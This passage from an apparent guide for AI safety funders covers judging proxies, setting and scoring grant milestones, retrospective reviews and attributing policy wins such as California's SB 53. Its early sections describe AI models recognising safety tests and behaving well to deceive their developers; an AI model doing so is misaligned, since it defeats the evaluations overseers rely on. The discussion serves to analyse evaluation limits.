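These correlations describe models that existed by mid-2024, such as Llama-3 70B, and later training methods may have changed the pattern. Some tests of resistance to misleading text probably measured something distinct in older models but no longer did by 2024. A funder would need to repeat the calculation on current models before relying on any figure.

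### Tests that a model may recognise

Evaluations of dangerous behaviour put an AI model in a situation where it could do harm, such as deceiving its operators or helping someone plan an attack. They are closer to what a safety funder cares about than a quiz on ethics is. A test of dangerous abilities can still give too low a result, because the testers may not find the instructions that bring out everything the model can do. Tests of how a model chooses to behave are harder still, because the model may recognise the test. Language models have sometimes written during a safety test that they are probably being tested.

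Suppose a safe model passes a test 98% of the time. A dangerous model passes 20% of the time if it mistakes the test for a real situation, and 98% of the time if it recognises the test. How strongly a pass indicates that a model is safe then depends on how often the dangerous model recognises the test.

| Chance that a dangerous model recognises the test | Likelihood ratio of a pass, in favour of safety | Confidence in safety after a pass, starting at 50% | Likelihood ratio of a failure, in favour of danger |
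|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.9 | 83% | 40 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 62% | 20.5 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 52% | 4.9 |

At 90%, passing the test provides almost no evidence, though failing it is still a serious warning. Repeating the test wouldn't help much, because a model that recognised it once would probably recognise it again.

A funder also needs to know what the developer did after the model failed earlier tests. Training a model until it passes may remove the dangerous tendency, or may suppress it only in situations that resemble the test. A result is more convincing if the testers kept their scenarios from the people who trained the model.

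### Ratings, people, papers and players

Some outside groups grade AI companies on safety, usually from published policies, test results and answers to questionnaires. These ratings mainly track what a company has promised and disclosed. A company can raise its grade by publishing a policy that it later ignores, and one that reports its accidents may look worse than one that hides them. Funders who pay for a campaign to improve companies' behaviour should therefore look for a decision that puts safety ahead of profit, such as delaying a release, as well as a better grade.

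The number of people who finish a training programme tracks how many could work on AI safety. It overstates the programme's effect if most of them would have entered the field anyway, or if employers have a fixed number of jobs and each graduate displaces someone almost as good. Some graduates will also go on to make AI systems more capable, but they count the same as those who work on safety.

Papers and citations show that researchers produced something and that other researchers noticed it, but not that a developer changed a system. Papers on crowded topics get more citations, and a paper that proves a popular method doesn't work may get few even if it saves other people years of effort. Ren and colleagues add that people often count work from a safety team or a famous safety researcher as safety research by default, even when it closely resembles ordinary capabilities work.

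Audience figures can overstate or understate a project's effect. *Universal Paperclips*, a browser game about an AI that makes paperclips at the expense of everything else, had more than 450,000 players in its first 11 days. One sceptic of funding such games didn't know of anyone who had gone into technical AI safety because of it, or any policy it had influenced. But someone who had assessed grants in this area knew several people who said they had first met AI safety ideas through the game, and thought it was probably worth more than $100,000. The number of players shows that the game reached people. The lack of a traceable effect is weak evidence that it did nothing, because few people can say what first interested them in a subject, and nobody had surveyed the players.

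All these measures get worse once money depends on them. Goodhart's law is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (Wentworth, 2022) gives the example of a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers stop the software from reporting errors, and customers have as many problems as before. A funder who pays for each person trained can expect shorter courses and easier admission.

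Selecting grantees by score can mislead a funder even if every grantee is honest. Suppose luck accounts for half of the variation in scores. The funder should then expect a grantee who scores 20 points above average to be only about 10 points above average in whatever the score is meant to measure. A funder who renews only the highest scorers will usually see their scores fall in the next round, and may wrongly conclude that the extra money made them worse.

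### Does evidence from weak systems carry over?

Even proxies that work perfectly for today's AI models may not work for the systems that could end humanity. Wentworth argues that if engineers can make AI safe in their usual way, by trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and improving it, people will probably do so and survive. The worlds in which AI kills everyone are therefore mostly ones where this process fails, and he argues that people who want to reduce existential risk should concentrate on those.

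Trial and error can fail because an AI system's abilities grow so suddenly that the first dangerous version has to be safe, or because the system behaves well in order to deceive its makers. Wentworth thinks simpler failures are at least as likely. People may train away the visible signs of a problem and leave its cause, or they may not know what to look for. Lead made petrol engines run more smoothly, for example, but no short laboratory test would have shown what it did to people's minds over several decades.

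He also quotes Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, on what happens when people optimise for things that are easy to measure. In one example, investors try to use their profits to affect the world but end up surrounded by advisers who manipulate them into believing they have done so. Philanthropists who depend on their grantees' reports are in much the same position.

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) replies that working by trial and error would be dangerous, but that nobody can know in advance that it must fail. Its author imagines very careful developers improving an AI system that already mostly accepts correction. They could test isolated copies in settings where the system seems to believe that nobody is watching, and inspect some of its internal workings. The author guesses at a 25% chance of disaster from sudden jumps in ability, 50% from deception and 70% from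 confusion about what the developers should be aiming for. Treating these as independent gives

0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 0.11

or roughly an 11% chance of success. The author and Wentworth agree that the plan would probably fail. They disagree about whether its failure is already certain.

A critic in the comments rejects proxies more broadly, arguing that people who choose an observable stand-in for something hard to observe usually misunderstand how the two are related. The critic says the evidence may then be as likely to move them in the wrong direction as the right one, so they would do better to ignore it. The heart drugs support this view, since each patient whose heartbeat improved made doctors more confident in a treatment that was killing people. Blood pressure is a counterexample, but only because researchers could check it against outcome data.

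Earlier experiments can be useful even when there is only one chance at the decisive AI system. A space probe also gets one launch, but its engineers learn a great deal by testing parts on the ground, because they know which physical laws will still apply in space. Nobody has comparable knowledge of what stays the same between today's AI models and far more capable ones. DeMets and colleagues similarly warn that a surrogate that works for chemotherapy may fail for checkpoint inhibitors, because the two kinds of cancer drug act on tumours differently.

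A method's failures on a proxy are probably a better guide to the real case than its successes. A method that misses crude deception by a weak model is unlikely to catch skilful deception by a strong one, unless the method itself improves with more capable AI. Success on the weak model is only modest evidence that the method will work on the strong one.

The advice to concentrate on the hardest cases doesn't follow automatically, either. Suppose there is a 60% chance that trial and error works, giving humanity a 90% chance of survival, and a 40% chance that it breaks down, giving humanity a 20% chance. A grant that raises survival from 90% to 92% in the easier case adds 1.2 percentage points to the overall chance of survival, while one that raises it from 20% to 22% in the harder case adds 0.8. Somebody also has to fund the trial and error, and funders can best tell whether their money achieved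 anything in the easier case.

### Four checks before relying on a proxy

A proxy for existential risk cannot meet Prentice's standard, but some proxies deserve more trust than others. Researchers can check a proxy against lesser harms that do happen, such as security breaches or fraud. If companies with worse audit results later suffer more breaches, the audits detect some real flaws, although they may still miss the ones that matter most.

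Using several proxies helps if they fail for different reasons. Two observations that each have a likelihood ratio of 3 give a combined ratio of 9 if they are independent under both hypotheses. If both scores rise only because the model became more capable, the second adds nothing. These checks matter for pilot grants too, because the proxy limits what a funder can learn from a pilot.

The table applies the checks to the auditors' score on planted flaws.

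| Check | What the funder should ask | The planted-flaw score |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | By what steps would a better score lead to a lower risk, and could the grant do harm by another route? | Better auditors find more flaws and developers fix them, but a pass could also encourage a reckless release |
| Validation on lesser harms | Has the score predicted any harm that people can count? | Compare auditors' scores with later breaches in the systems they approved |
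| Different flaws | What other evidence would remain if this score were wrong? | Add reports from the developer's staff and a record of releases that audits delayed |
| Resistance to gaming | What is the cheapest way to raise the score without reducing the risk? | Auditors could learn the usual kinds of planted flaw, so an independent tester should keep them secret and change them each time |

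## Setting milestones before a grant and reviewing them afterwards

A funder learns more from a proxy if somebody predicted the result in advance. A milestone is a dated, checkable event on the way to a grant's goal, which the funder and grantee agree on before the funder pays anything. If they wait until afterwards, they can interpret almost anything the grantee has done as what the funder was hoping for.

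Many donors have no such record. Future Matters, a Berlin nonprofit, found that 13 of 22 large donors couldn't tell whether work on AI governance achieves anything. All 22 take well-paid jobs in order to give money away, and the 13 included four of the six who work at leading AI companies. Even if the 22 were a random sample, the true share among such donors could be anywhere from about 39% to 77%. Future Matters also has an interest in how donors see the field because it relies on donors, including Founders Pledge, which helps entrepreneurs give to charity and awarded it $301,600.

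### From a decision to a written list

In August 2026 an adviser to large donors proposed a simple procedure for such grants. He sells this kind of help, so he has a reason to think donors need more of it, but a funder can follow the steps without hiring anyone.

The funder first identifies the decision that the information will inform. In the hypothetical audit campaign, it might pay $1 million now and decide in a year whether to pay the second million. It then asks which results would change that decision. If none would, the reports will waste the grantee's time and its own.

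Next, the funder and the grantee agree in writing on a few outcomes, such as a committee vote for the bill. Holding 50 meetings with legislators wouldn't count, because the campaign controls that completely. Each milestone needs a date and a source that a stranger could check. The list should also cover events that would make the grant pointless, such as developers accepting outside audits without a law.

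The grantee then puts a probability on each milestone. According to the adviser, fundraisers often offer donors a list of impressive targets, and asking the staff who run the programme for percentages shows how likely those targets really are. A list full of 95% chances is also a warning, because the grantee may have picked things that would be hard to miss. The funder should write down its own probabilities before it sees the grantee's. (Both could also do this for a smaller or larger grant, to show what extra money would change.)

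Once a year, someone scores every milestone, including those that were missed. The funder then changes its plans based on the results, which need not mean ending funding for every grantee that missed a target.

The adviser helped draw up a plan like this with a climate advocacy group in 2025. It gave these chances of success:

| Target | Chance |
|---|---|
| Protect funding for an Energy Department loan programme | 25% |
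| Keep tax credits for advanced geothermal and nuclear power until at least 2029 | 60% |
| Pass a bill on the emissions intensity of goods by the end of the current Congress | House 20%, Senate 30% |
| Pass a charge on carbon-intensive imports in the next Congress | House 20%, Senate 25% |
| Pass an energy bill with meaningful regulatory reform in 2027 | House 15%, Senate 30% |
| Or pass one in 2029 | House 20%, Senate 30% |
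| Pass a bipartisan bill on building permits in the current Congress | 65% |

These 11 probabilities add up to 3.4, so the group was telling its donor to expect it to miss about two thirds of its targets. Few groups are that frank when they raise money. The plan has weaknesses too. Two honest people could disagree about whether a reform was "meaningful", and a fallback target, given a 75% chance, was only to have "groundwork laid" for a later permits bill. Several targets will take years to settle, so an annual review would also need some that can be judged sooner. Whether the group deserves credit for an outcome is a separate question, since the tax credits might have survived without it.

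Some grantmakers dislike working this way. One at a sister fund of the Long-Term Future Fund planned to check on his grantees but rarely made specific forecasts, because he found turning a vague hope into a precise question "hard and scary". He worried that finding good proxies would take more effort than evaluating the grant, and he preferred to recognise success when he saw it. These reasons are fair for a $10,000 grant but poor for a $2 million one, where a day spent on the wording is a tiny expense by comparison.

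### Scoring the probabilities

Calibration and the Brier score apply to a grantee's forecasts just as they do to an AI model's confidence. For each milestone, let *p* be the stated probability and *o* be 1 if the milestone happened and 0 if it didn't. Then

Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

and lower is better. Suppose the audit campaign agrees on four milestones for its first year.

| Milestone | Stated probability | Happened? | Squared error |
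|---|---|---|---|
| A legislator introduces the bill | 0.8 | Yes | 0.04 |
| A committee approves it | 0.5 | Yes | 0.25 |
| Two developers accept outside audits | 0.4 | No | 0.16 |
| The bill becomes law | 0.3 | No | 0.09 |
| Average | | | 0.135 |

Giving every milestone a 50% chance would have scored 0.25. A campaign that achieved the same things but gave every milestone a 90% chance would have scored 0.41.

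The score also rewards honesty, at least on paper. If a grantee believes the probability is *q* but states *p*, it should expect a score of

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

Only the first part depends on what the grantee says, and it is zero when *p* = *q*. A grantee who believes the probability is 30% but reports 50% should expect a score of 0.25 instead of 0.21. But a slightly worse score a year from now matters little if reporting the higher number wins the grantee $2 million. A funder who wants honest probabilities therefore has to show that it will sometimes back a plan with low probabilities.

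The second part of the formula creates a different problem, which is that ranking grantees by their Brier scores would reward safe targets. A grantee who honestly gives every milestone a 95% chance should expect a score of 0.05, while one who honestly gives every milestone a 30% chance should expect 0.21. A better test is to compare the grantee's forecasts with those the funder wrote down for the same milestones, so that both are scored on equally hard questions.

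### Twenty milestones say very little

Take a hypothetical grantee with 20 milestones, each of which it gives a 30% chance. If those numbers are right and the milestones are independent, it should meet six, with a standard deviation of about 2:

√(20 × 0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 2.05

Another grantee makes the same claims, but its true rate is 15%, so it should meet three milestones on average. The two grantees can easily get similar results by chance.

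| Milestones met | Probability if the rate is 30% | Probability if the rate is 15% | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8% | 22.9% | 8.2 in favour of 15% |
| 3 | 7.2% | 24.3% | 3.4 in favour of 15% |
| 4 | 13.0% | 18.2% | 1.4 in favour of 15% |
| 5 | 17.9% | 10.3% | 1.7 in favour of 30% |
| 6 | 19.2% | 4.5% | 4.2 in favour of 30% |

Four or five successes would barely change the funder's suspicion that the grantee is overconfident. Even three, the expected number if the grantee is overconfident, would raise that suspicion only from 50% to 77%.

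Fifty milestones make a more reliable test. A funder who distrusted any grantee meeting nine or fewer would wrongly suspect a well-calibrated grantee about 4% of the time and catch the overconfident one about 79% of the time. But a grantee with five milestones a year needs ten years to reach 50, and by then the staff and strategy will have changed.

Milestones are seldom independent. Most of the climate group's targets depended on the same few politicians, so one election could make them fail together. If the results of each pair of the 20 milestones had a correlation of just 0.2, the standard deviation of the number met would rise from about 2 to 4.5. A well-calibrated grantee could then easily meet only one or two.

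A funder can reach 50 milestones in a single year by pooling those of ten grantees. The pooled results show whether the grantees as a group promise too much, though not which of them do. They also show how accurate the funder's own forecasts are, which may be more useful to the funder because it will still be making grants after most of these projects have ended.

### Looking back without a forecast

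Very few funders of AI safety have a record like this, so reviewers have had to judge old grants from whatever they could find. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) looked up the people the fund had supported in November 2018 and April 2019, who had had at least two years to produce something. He briefly searched Google and two online forums and contacted hardly anyone, aiming to get most of the value in a fraction of the time. He was surprised that neither the fund nor one of its large donors had already done the same.

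| Sempere's verdict | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Sempere left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest. He put the success rate at 30 to 40%, but 11 of the 23 grants he included met or beat expectations, which is 48% of the 23 and 39% of all 28. If the six grants with unknown outcomes all went well, the rate among the 23 would be 74%. Those six also received more than a third of the money, so the review doesn't cover how the most expensive group turned out.

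At first he counted the lack of information against these grantees. After following up on some of them, he found they had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. He later estimated that his review contained two significant mistakes and about half a dozen minor ones.

The two verdicts Sempere published in detail rest on fairly thin evidence. One grant, of $39,000, went to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. His videos had averaged about 20,000 views at the time of the grant, and the nine he made over the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere called this more successful than expected, but admitted that what matters is whether the videos lead to new researchers, donors or some wider change. The other grant, of $50,000, supported a community centre in Moscow. The organiser told Sempere that the money had kept the centre running until it could support itself, and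 he judged the grant as successful as expected.

The reviewer judged the grants against his own expectations. He found the fund's reasoning for some of them opaque, so nobody can say how closely his expectations matched those of the people who chose the grants. If in 2018 those people had written down a probability and a date for each result they expected, readers could compare the two.

Sempere kept the full grant-by-grant version private because he thought a public verdict could hurt people who had taken a reasonable risk and failed, especially if he had misjudged them. Some of the fund's managers saw the private version and found it at least somewhat useful. Keeping it private seems a sensible compromise for grants to individuals, though other funders can't check or learn from most of his judgements.

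In 2022 a critic calculated that EA Funds, which ran the Long-Term Future Fund, had received about $50 million, and said it had never published an assessment of a grant after making it. The fund did pay for some retrospective work, but one of its managers said they were unhappy with the results and were looking for something better. The fund also used what a manager called lightweight internal measures to assess its grants for people learning new skills. These suggested that the grants were often useful, but outsiders can't test that finding.

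### What grantees say about themselves

Asking grantees costs less, but the funder hears only from those who reply. *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* covers 73 grants that the blogger Scott Alexander awarded in two rounds, at a total cost of about $3 million. The projects range from new drugs to land taxes, and some concern AI safety. Most of the text is in the grantees' own words, followed by his comments.

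At least 17 of the 73 grantees sent no update. Thirteen were from the older round of 40 grants and four from the newer round of 33, so grantees seem to lose touch over time. Some missed the request because it went to their spam folders. When Alexander searched for those who had not replied, he found one running a university AI safety group in Argentina and no trace of two others. If failed grantees are twice as likely as successful ones to stay silent, a funder who gave a grant a 50% chance of success should lower that to 33% after hearing nothing. Funders can avoid much of this guesswork by making the final payment depend on a report.

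Alexander was most impressed by the groups that lobby governments, but he quickly doubted this impression. Lobbyists may just be better than scientists at sounding successful, and politicians may be good at making visitors feel heard without changing anything. He had also spoken to grantmakers who funded a lobbying group that seemed excellent, then feared it was doing harm by drawing attention away from better ones. His science grantees could show him published papers, but he couldn't tell whether the papers had led to anything useful.

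These doubts are stronger for AI policy, where grantees often report outputs as if they were outcomes. The adviser gives the example of a project whose staff boasted of making 20 policy recommendations. When he pressed them, they said that governments had adopted only four, at least partly. That might be a very good result, but the donor had never asked how many were adopted.

Another group reported that someone it had placed in government had written the memo on an AI safety decision for the National Security Council. According to the adviser, the administration had ignored the memo and done the opposite about a week before that report. The placement would have met the milestones "a graduate holds a government job in two years' time" and "a graduate writes a memo for senior officials", but the milestone that mattered was what the officials decided.

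### When a funder can measure the result

GiveWell only began publishing systematic reviews of its health grants in 2025, even though they are much easier to assess than grants to reduce existential risk. It admits in *Looking Back to Give Better Webinar Transcript* (2026) that it hadn't always done this as well as it should. For these reviews, which it calls lookbacks, researchers gather new data two or three years after a grant, talk to the grantee and other people involved, and rebuild the original estimate of cost-effectiveness.

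GiveWell's *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (2025) describes the first two reviews, which estimate that one programme prevented more deaths than expected and the other fewer. New Incentives pays small sums to parents in northern Nigeria who bring their children for vaccination. GiveWell had expected its first $17 million to prevent 4,300 deaths and now estimates 7,900, mainly because each child cost about $20 to enrol instead of $40. Helen Keller Intl supplies vitamin A to young children in Nigeria. GiveWell had expected the $5.5 million spent in the first two years to prevent 2,200 deaths and now estimates 450, because fewer children lacked the vitamin than it had assumed and more would have received it anyway.

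GiveWell has years of practice and works on programmes whose effects can be counted, yet its estimates were wrong by a factor of almost two in one case and almost five in the other. AI safety funders have no reason to expect their own estimates to be closer. GiveWell could find its errors because it had written down a number for each assumption, so new data could show which numbers were wrong.

GiveWell's review of New Incentives also contained an error, which GiveWell found twelve days after publication. GiveWell had estimated that its $120 million in total funding for the programme had prevented or would prevent about 27,000 deaths. It raised the estimate to about 45,000.

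Of the cases in GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better*, the one about chlorine dispensers for drinking water should most worry funders who rely on grantees' reports. GiveWell gave about $65 million for the dispensers in 2022, and the charity's routine monitoring looked good. Then a separate study in Kenya suggested that far fewer people were using the chlorine, so GiveWell and the charity commissioned independent surveys in Uganda and Malawi. The surveys found about a third as many people using the dispensers as GiveWell had estimated, and GiveWell did not renew the grant.

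A review can also justify giving more. A 2021 grant helped Fortify Health, which adds nutrients to flour, expand its production 30-fold, reach more people than planned and spend much less than its budget. GiveWell reviewed that grant and then renewed its support with $10 million over two years, according to its *May 2026 updates* (2026). It also used the review to work out why its original estimate had been too low.

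GiveWell's lookback on a programme in Tanzania is the closest of these cases to AI policy. Between 2016 and 2022, GiveWell spent $13 million on advisers who helped the government improve the treatment of childhood pneumonia. The share of clinics stocking the right antibiotic rose from about 48% to 90%. That is an impressive milestone, but the government was already working towards the same goal, so it is unclear how much the advisers contributed. GiveWell found some indirect evidence that the programme helped, because stocks of this medicine grew faster than those of medicines the advisers hadn't worked on. It was still less confident about this programme than about those in its other lookbacks.

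### Hindsight, friendship and paperwork

Reviewers who know how a project ended tend to remember having expected that outcome. Alexander writes that whenever he had wondered how a clever idea would get beyond an interesting first result, the worry almost always turned out to be right. He may well be correct, but memory is unreliable here, and only notes made at the time could show how often he had the same doubt about projects that went on to succeed. He also says he should have been able to predict that one group would fade after making a homemade COVID vaccine. If he had recorded a probability beforehand, such as 20%, he could check whether he had partly predicted it.

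Closeness between funders and grantees is harder to remove. AI safety is a small field, and one critic argues that grantmakers' friendly relations with researchers may subtly affect their decisions. He also says that the largest funders judge most governance applications informally, without written criteria. He sent a draft to the five largest institutional funders and says that none of the corrections he received changed this point. The Long-Term Future Fund hoped to use outside reviewers for its retrospective work, but expected to find them within the same community, because people outside it would know less about which results matter. Someone with no stake in the field can still check a milestone that has a clear date and source, such as whether a committee voted.

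Reporting takes time from the work a funder is paying for. The adviser thinks a plan should take a grantee about half a day a year. Someone who had done this reporting at a grantee organisation replied that it usually takes longer than that for a single funder, and becomes extremely time-consuming when several funders each negotiate their own list. The adviser answered that his climate plan would take less than ten minutes to fill in, since each line needs only "passed" or "didn't pass". They are probably talking about different tasks, since scoring clear milestones is quick but agreeing on them and explaining the misses isn't. Both thought funders should share one set of indicators. The adviser added that funders should arrange this among themselves, because a grantee is in a weak position to ask.

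### Long shots and fixed targets

The Transformative AI Fund practices hits-based giving, which relies on a few large successes to make up for many failures. Fixed targets seem to suit this approach badly. Grantees that have to meet their milestones will choose modest ones, and a funder that punishes missed milestones will soon have no risky projects left. Sempere was disappointed by the success rate he found among the Long-Term Future Fund's grants, but thought it might mean that the fund was taking the right amount of risk.

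A low success rate might come from taking big risks, but a careless fund would also have one. Suppose a good fund makes 20 grants, each with a 5% chance of a huge success, and a poor fund makes 20 grants, each with a 1% chance. The good fund will have no huge successes 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), and the poor one 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). Someone who was 50% sure that a fund was the good one should still be 30% sure after 20 failures. Funders therefore learn very slowly if they wait for huge successes, and a fund can excuse almost any record by saying that it takes big risks.

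Milestones can speed up learning if the funder states low odds openly and breaks each long shot into steps. A 5% chance of success might consist of a 50% chance that a research team gets its method to work on a small model, then a 40% chance that it works on a large one, then a 25% chance that a major developer adopts it. With 20 such grants, about ten should pass the first step within a year or so. If only three do, the funder has learned that its forecasts are far too hopeful, long before it could have expected a success. The adviser is also content with one success in eight, provided both sides knew the odds at the start.

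Early success can also mislead. Several of Alexander's grantees got impressively far, then stopped halfway. In this example, passing the first step should only raise the chance of a hit from 5% to 10%. A funder who treats that step as a success in itself has gone back to counting outputs.

Plans also change, sometimes for good reasons. One of Alexander's grantees tried to influence how the World Health Organization chooses strains for flu vaccines, attended its meetings, and concluded that it couldn't. Another group tried to bring a new voting method to Seattle. The city council put a rival method on the ballot, apparently hoping that neither would pass, and the rival won. Alexander couldn't say whether that made the grant a success. A third team built software to check the design of drug trials, then moved to AI safety when GPT-4 appeared.

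The funder can score these grantees' original milestones as missed and then agree on new ones, with new dates and probabilities. Holding the grantees to their first targets would be a mistake, and deleting those targets would be a worse one. In the third team's case, the funder would learn that it had misjudged the software, even if its judgment of the people was sound.

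## Working out whether an advocacy or policy grant made a difference

A funder can record that the milestone "the bill becomes law" was met without knowing whether its grant contributed. Attribution means working out how much of a result a programme caused and how much would have happened anyway. Bednet researchers can compare many villages, but a legislature passes a particular bill only once, and most of the people who know why it passed have reasons to give a slanted account.

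### Why credit is hard to assign

In 2010 the US Congress passed health care reform, while a bill to limit carbon emissions never reached the Senate floor. Both followed more than a decade of well-funded campaigning by broad coalitions. *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt, Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2011) compares the two and suggests that the difference in outcome may have been mainly luck.

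Many groups work on a major law, so their shares of the credit may not add up to one law. Suppose a bill is one vote short, and two campaigns with different funders each win over a different senator. The bill would have passed with either campaign alone, so neither was decisive, although it would have failed without both. If the bill was two votes short, it needed both campaigns. Each funder can then truthfully say that the law wouldn't exist without its campaign, but if both record a whole law, they count it twice.

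Causes can also make little progress for decades and then advance suddenly. Lawyers and campaigners worked slowly towards the 2010 repeal of "don't ask, don't tell", the policy that kept openly gay people out of the US military. A funder reviewing their work in 2005 might have called it a failure.

Opponents respond to tactics that work. Teles and Schmitt recall that flooding Congress with phone calls was effective until everyone did it. An early victory can even backfire by prompting opponents to mobilize, so meeting a milestone may leave a campaign further from its final goal.

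Advocates need credit to raise money and tend to overstate their part. Politicians usually want voters to think that a popular law was their own idea. If a group boasts of having written a governor's policy, the governor's staff may stop returning its calls, so the most influential groups may say the least in public.

### Mayne's six steps

The evaluator John Mayne developed contribution analysis for programmes that experiments can't test. A reviewer checks a causal story against evidence and rival explanations, then asks whether a reasonable person would conclude that the grant helped bring about the law, rather than whether it caused the law. The table applies the six steps in Mayne's four-page guide, *Contribution Analysis* (ILAC, 2008), to the hypothetical $2 million grant for an audit law.

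| Step | What the reviewer does | The audit grant |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Set out the problem | Choose the question, decide how much confidence the decision needs, and ask whether a programme of this size could plausibly have mattered | The funder wants to know whether to renew. Could $2 million have moved votes if developers spent far more on the other side? |
| 2. Write the theory of change | List the assumptions, the risks to them and the other influences, and note who disputes the account | Rival explanations include a governor who already wanted a law and a frightening accident |
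| 3. Gather existing evidence | Look for evidence on results, on assumptions and on the other influences | Voting records, dated drafts, press reports |
| 4. Assemble the story | Find the weak links and ask whether outsiders believe it | The campaign met three undecided legislators, but nobody knows why they voted yes |
| 5. Seek more evidence | Collect new data only where the story is weak | Interview the three legislators and the lobbyists who opposed the bill |
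| 6. Revise the story | Correct it, then return to step 4 if it is still weak | The campaign probably won two of the votes, and the accident won the third |

Mayne accepts the story if it meets four conditions. The reasoning behind the programme must be sound, and at least some of the main participants must agree with it. Staff must have carried out the planned activities, and the expected chain of results must have occurred. The reviewer must also have examined the other influences and either found them minor or given them their share of the credit.

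The fourth condition takes the most work, and a friendly reviewer can easily skimp on it. BetterEvaluation's *Contribution analysis* describes a careful review of how two forestry research centres had affected logging in the Congo Basin. The reviewers interviewed 65 people, read 130 documents and made three case studies. They concluded that the centres had had the most effect through national management standards and the criteria for certifying timber companies. They then had this account checked in three separate ways, including by a reviewer who picked out questionable points. Few funders would pay for a review this thorough after a $2 million grant.

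Reviews of this quality are also rare in policy work. *Contribution Analysis in Policy Work* (Kane, Levine and colleagues) says that advocacy evaluation has lacked rigorous examples of how to trace a policy change to its causes.

Even a thorough contribution analysis doesn't measure the size of a grant's effect, which a funder needs to know when comparing grants. *Tools and Tips* (2021), a guide from the evaluation consultancy Itad, warns that the method doesn't suit questions about return on investment. The method can support the conclusion that a campaign helped, but not distinguish whether it raised a bill's chances from 20% to 30% or from 20% to 21%.

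### Four tests for a piece of evidence

Process tracing is a method for judging how strongly each piece of evidence supports one explanation of an event over its rivals. Political scientists use it on events that happened once, and on some that never happened. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) gives the example of Nina Tannenwald's research on why the United States did not use nuclear weapons again after 1945. She proposed that horror at the first bombs had created a taboo. Before testing that against other explanations, she had to establish that people were horrified and how widespread the horror was.

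Collier distinguishes four tests of evidence by whether an explanation must pass the test to survive and whether passing is enough to confirm it. A funder can apply each test to the claim that the grant was decisive, meaning that the audit bill passed and would have failed without the grant.

- **Straw in the wind.** A newspaper repeats the campaign's arguments in the week of the vote. This slightly favours the claim, and its absence would slightly weaken it.
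- **Hoop.** The campaign began before the deciding legislators had made up their minds. The claim has to jump through this hoop. If those legislators had all promised their votes before the campaign existed, the grant can't have been decisive, but plenty of useless campaigns also start early enough.
- **Smoking gun.** The bill passed by one vote, and a legislator had written privately to a colleague that the campaign's briefing had changed her mind. This all but proves the claim. Not finding such a letter proves little, because most legislators never write one.
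- **Doubly decisive.** A complete and honest record of why each legislator voted would either confirm the claim or eliminate it. BetterEvaluation says that evaluators rarely have evidence this good.

A reviewer should choose the tests before looking at the evidence, for the same reason a funder should write down milestones in advance. Almost any document can look like decisive evidence to a reviewer who has already found it and wants to believe the grant made a difference.

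### How likely is it that the audit grant was decisive?

The funder gave the audit bill a 30% chance of passing with the grant and 20% without it. In 100 such cases, 20 bills would pass anyway and another 10 would pass only because of the grant. If the bill passes, the chance that the grant was decisive is therefore

(0.30 − 0.20) / 0.30 = 1/3

A funder with 100 grants like this would see about 30 laws pass and could take credit for 10. If it took credit for all 30, it would overstate its impact threefold.

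Suppose the law contains whole paragraphs copied from the grantee's draft, and that this is four times as likely if the grant was decisive as if it wasn't. The odds that the grant was decisive rise from 1:2 to 4:2, so the probability rises from one third to two thirds. The copying isn't stronger evidence because staff who had already settled on a law may borrow someone's wording to save themselves work.

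The funder should also decide what to conclude if it finds no copied text. If copying happens in 80% of decisive cases and 20% of others, finding none would cut the probability from one third to 11%. If the figures are 8% and 2%, the ratio between them is still four, but finding none would only cut the probability to 32%.

The same calculation gives rough numbers for the four tests. The first two columns of figures are hypothetical, and the funder starts at one third.

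| Test | Chance of finding the evidence if the grant was decisive | Chance if it was not | Probability after finding it | Probability after looking and not finding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 43% | 25% |
| Hoop | 98% | 60% | 45% | 2% |
| Smoking gun | 30% | 1% | 94% | 26% |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 2% | 96% | 2% |

In a 2019 addendum, Collier welcomed other researchers' work replacing his yes-or-no categories with a continuous scale like this one. The numbers are guesses, but writing them down stops a reviewer from treating a passed hoop test as proof.

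The starting figure of one third assumes that the grant never hurt the bill's chances. But a clumsy campaign might provoke developers into fighting a bill they would otherwise have ignored. Suppose that in 5 cases out of 100, this defeats a bill that would have passed. If the grant still raises the number of laws from 20 to 30, it must also cause 15 bills to pass that would have failed. Half of the 30 laws would then have passed because of the grant, and 5 of the 70 failures would have happened because of it. So if the funder's two original estimates are right, the probability that a law passed because of the grant is at least one third, and it is higher only if the grant would also have caused some bills to fail.

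### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, is a real example. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced an earlier and stronger bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because of objections from the tech industry, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Their final report, published on 17 June 2025, recommended a "trust, but verify" approach without endorsing any bill.

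Three weeks later Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53, which already protected whistleblowers, to make large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. His *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025) says the new provisions drew on the experts' recommendations. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

In California, a bill's sponsors are outside groups that help write it and lobby for it. A funder of such a group would want to know whether SB 53 would have become law without its sponsors. The table grades the public evidence on this question.

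| Evidence | Bearing on the claim that the sponsors were decisive | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Wiener had carried SB 1047 and tried again after the veto | Against, since he might have persisted without them | Straw in the wind |
| SB 53 protected whistleblowers before Wiener added the disclosure rules | For, since the experts' final report can't explain the whole law | Hoop test, which one rival explanation fails |
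| Wiener credited the experts with the disclosure rules | Against, since the main provisions may have come from them | Straw in the wind |
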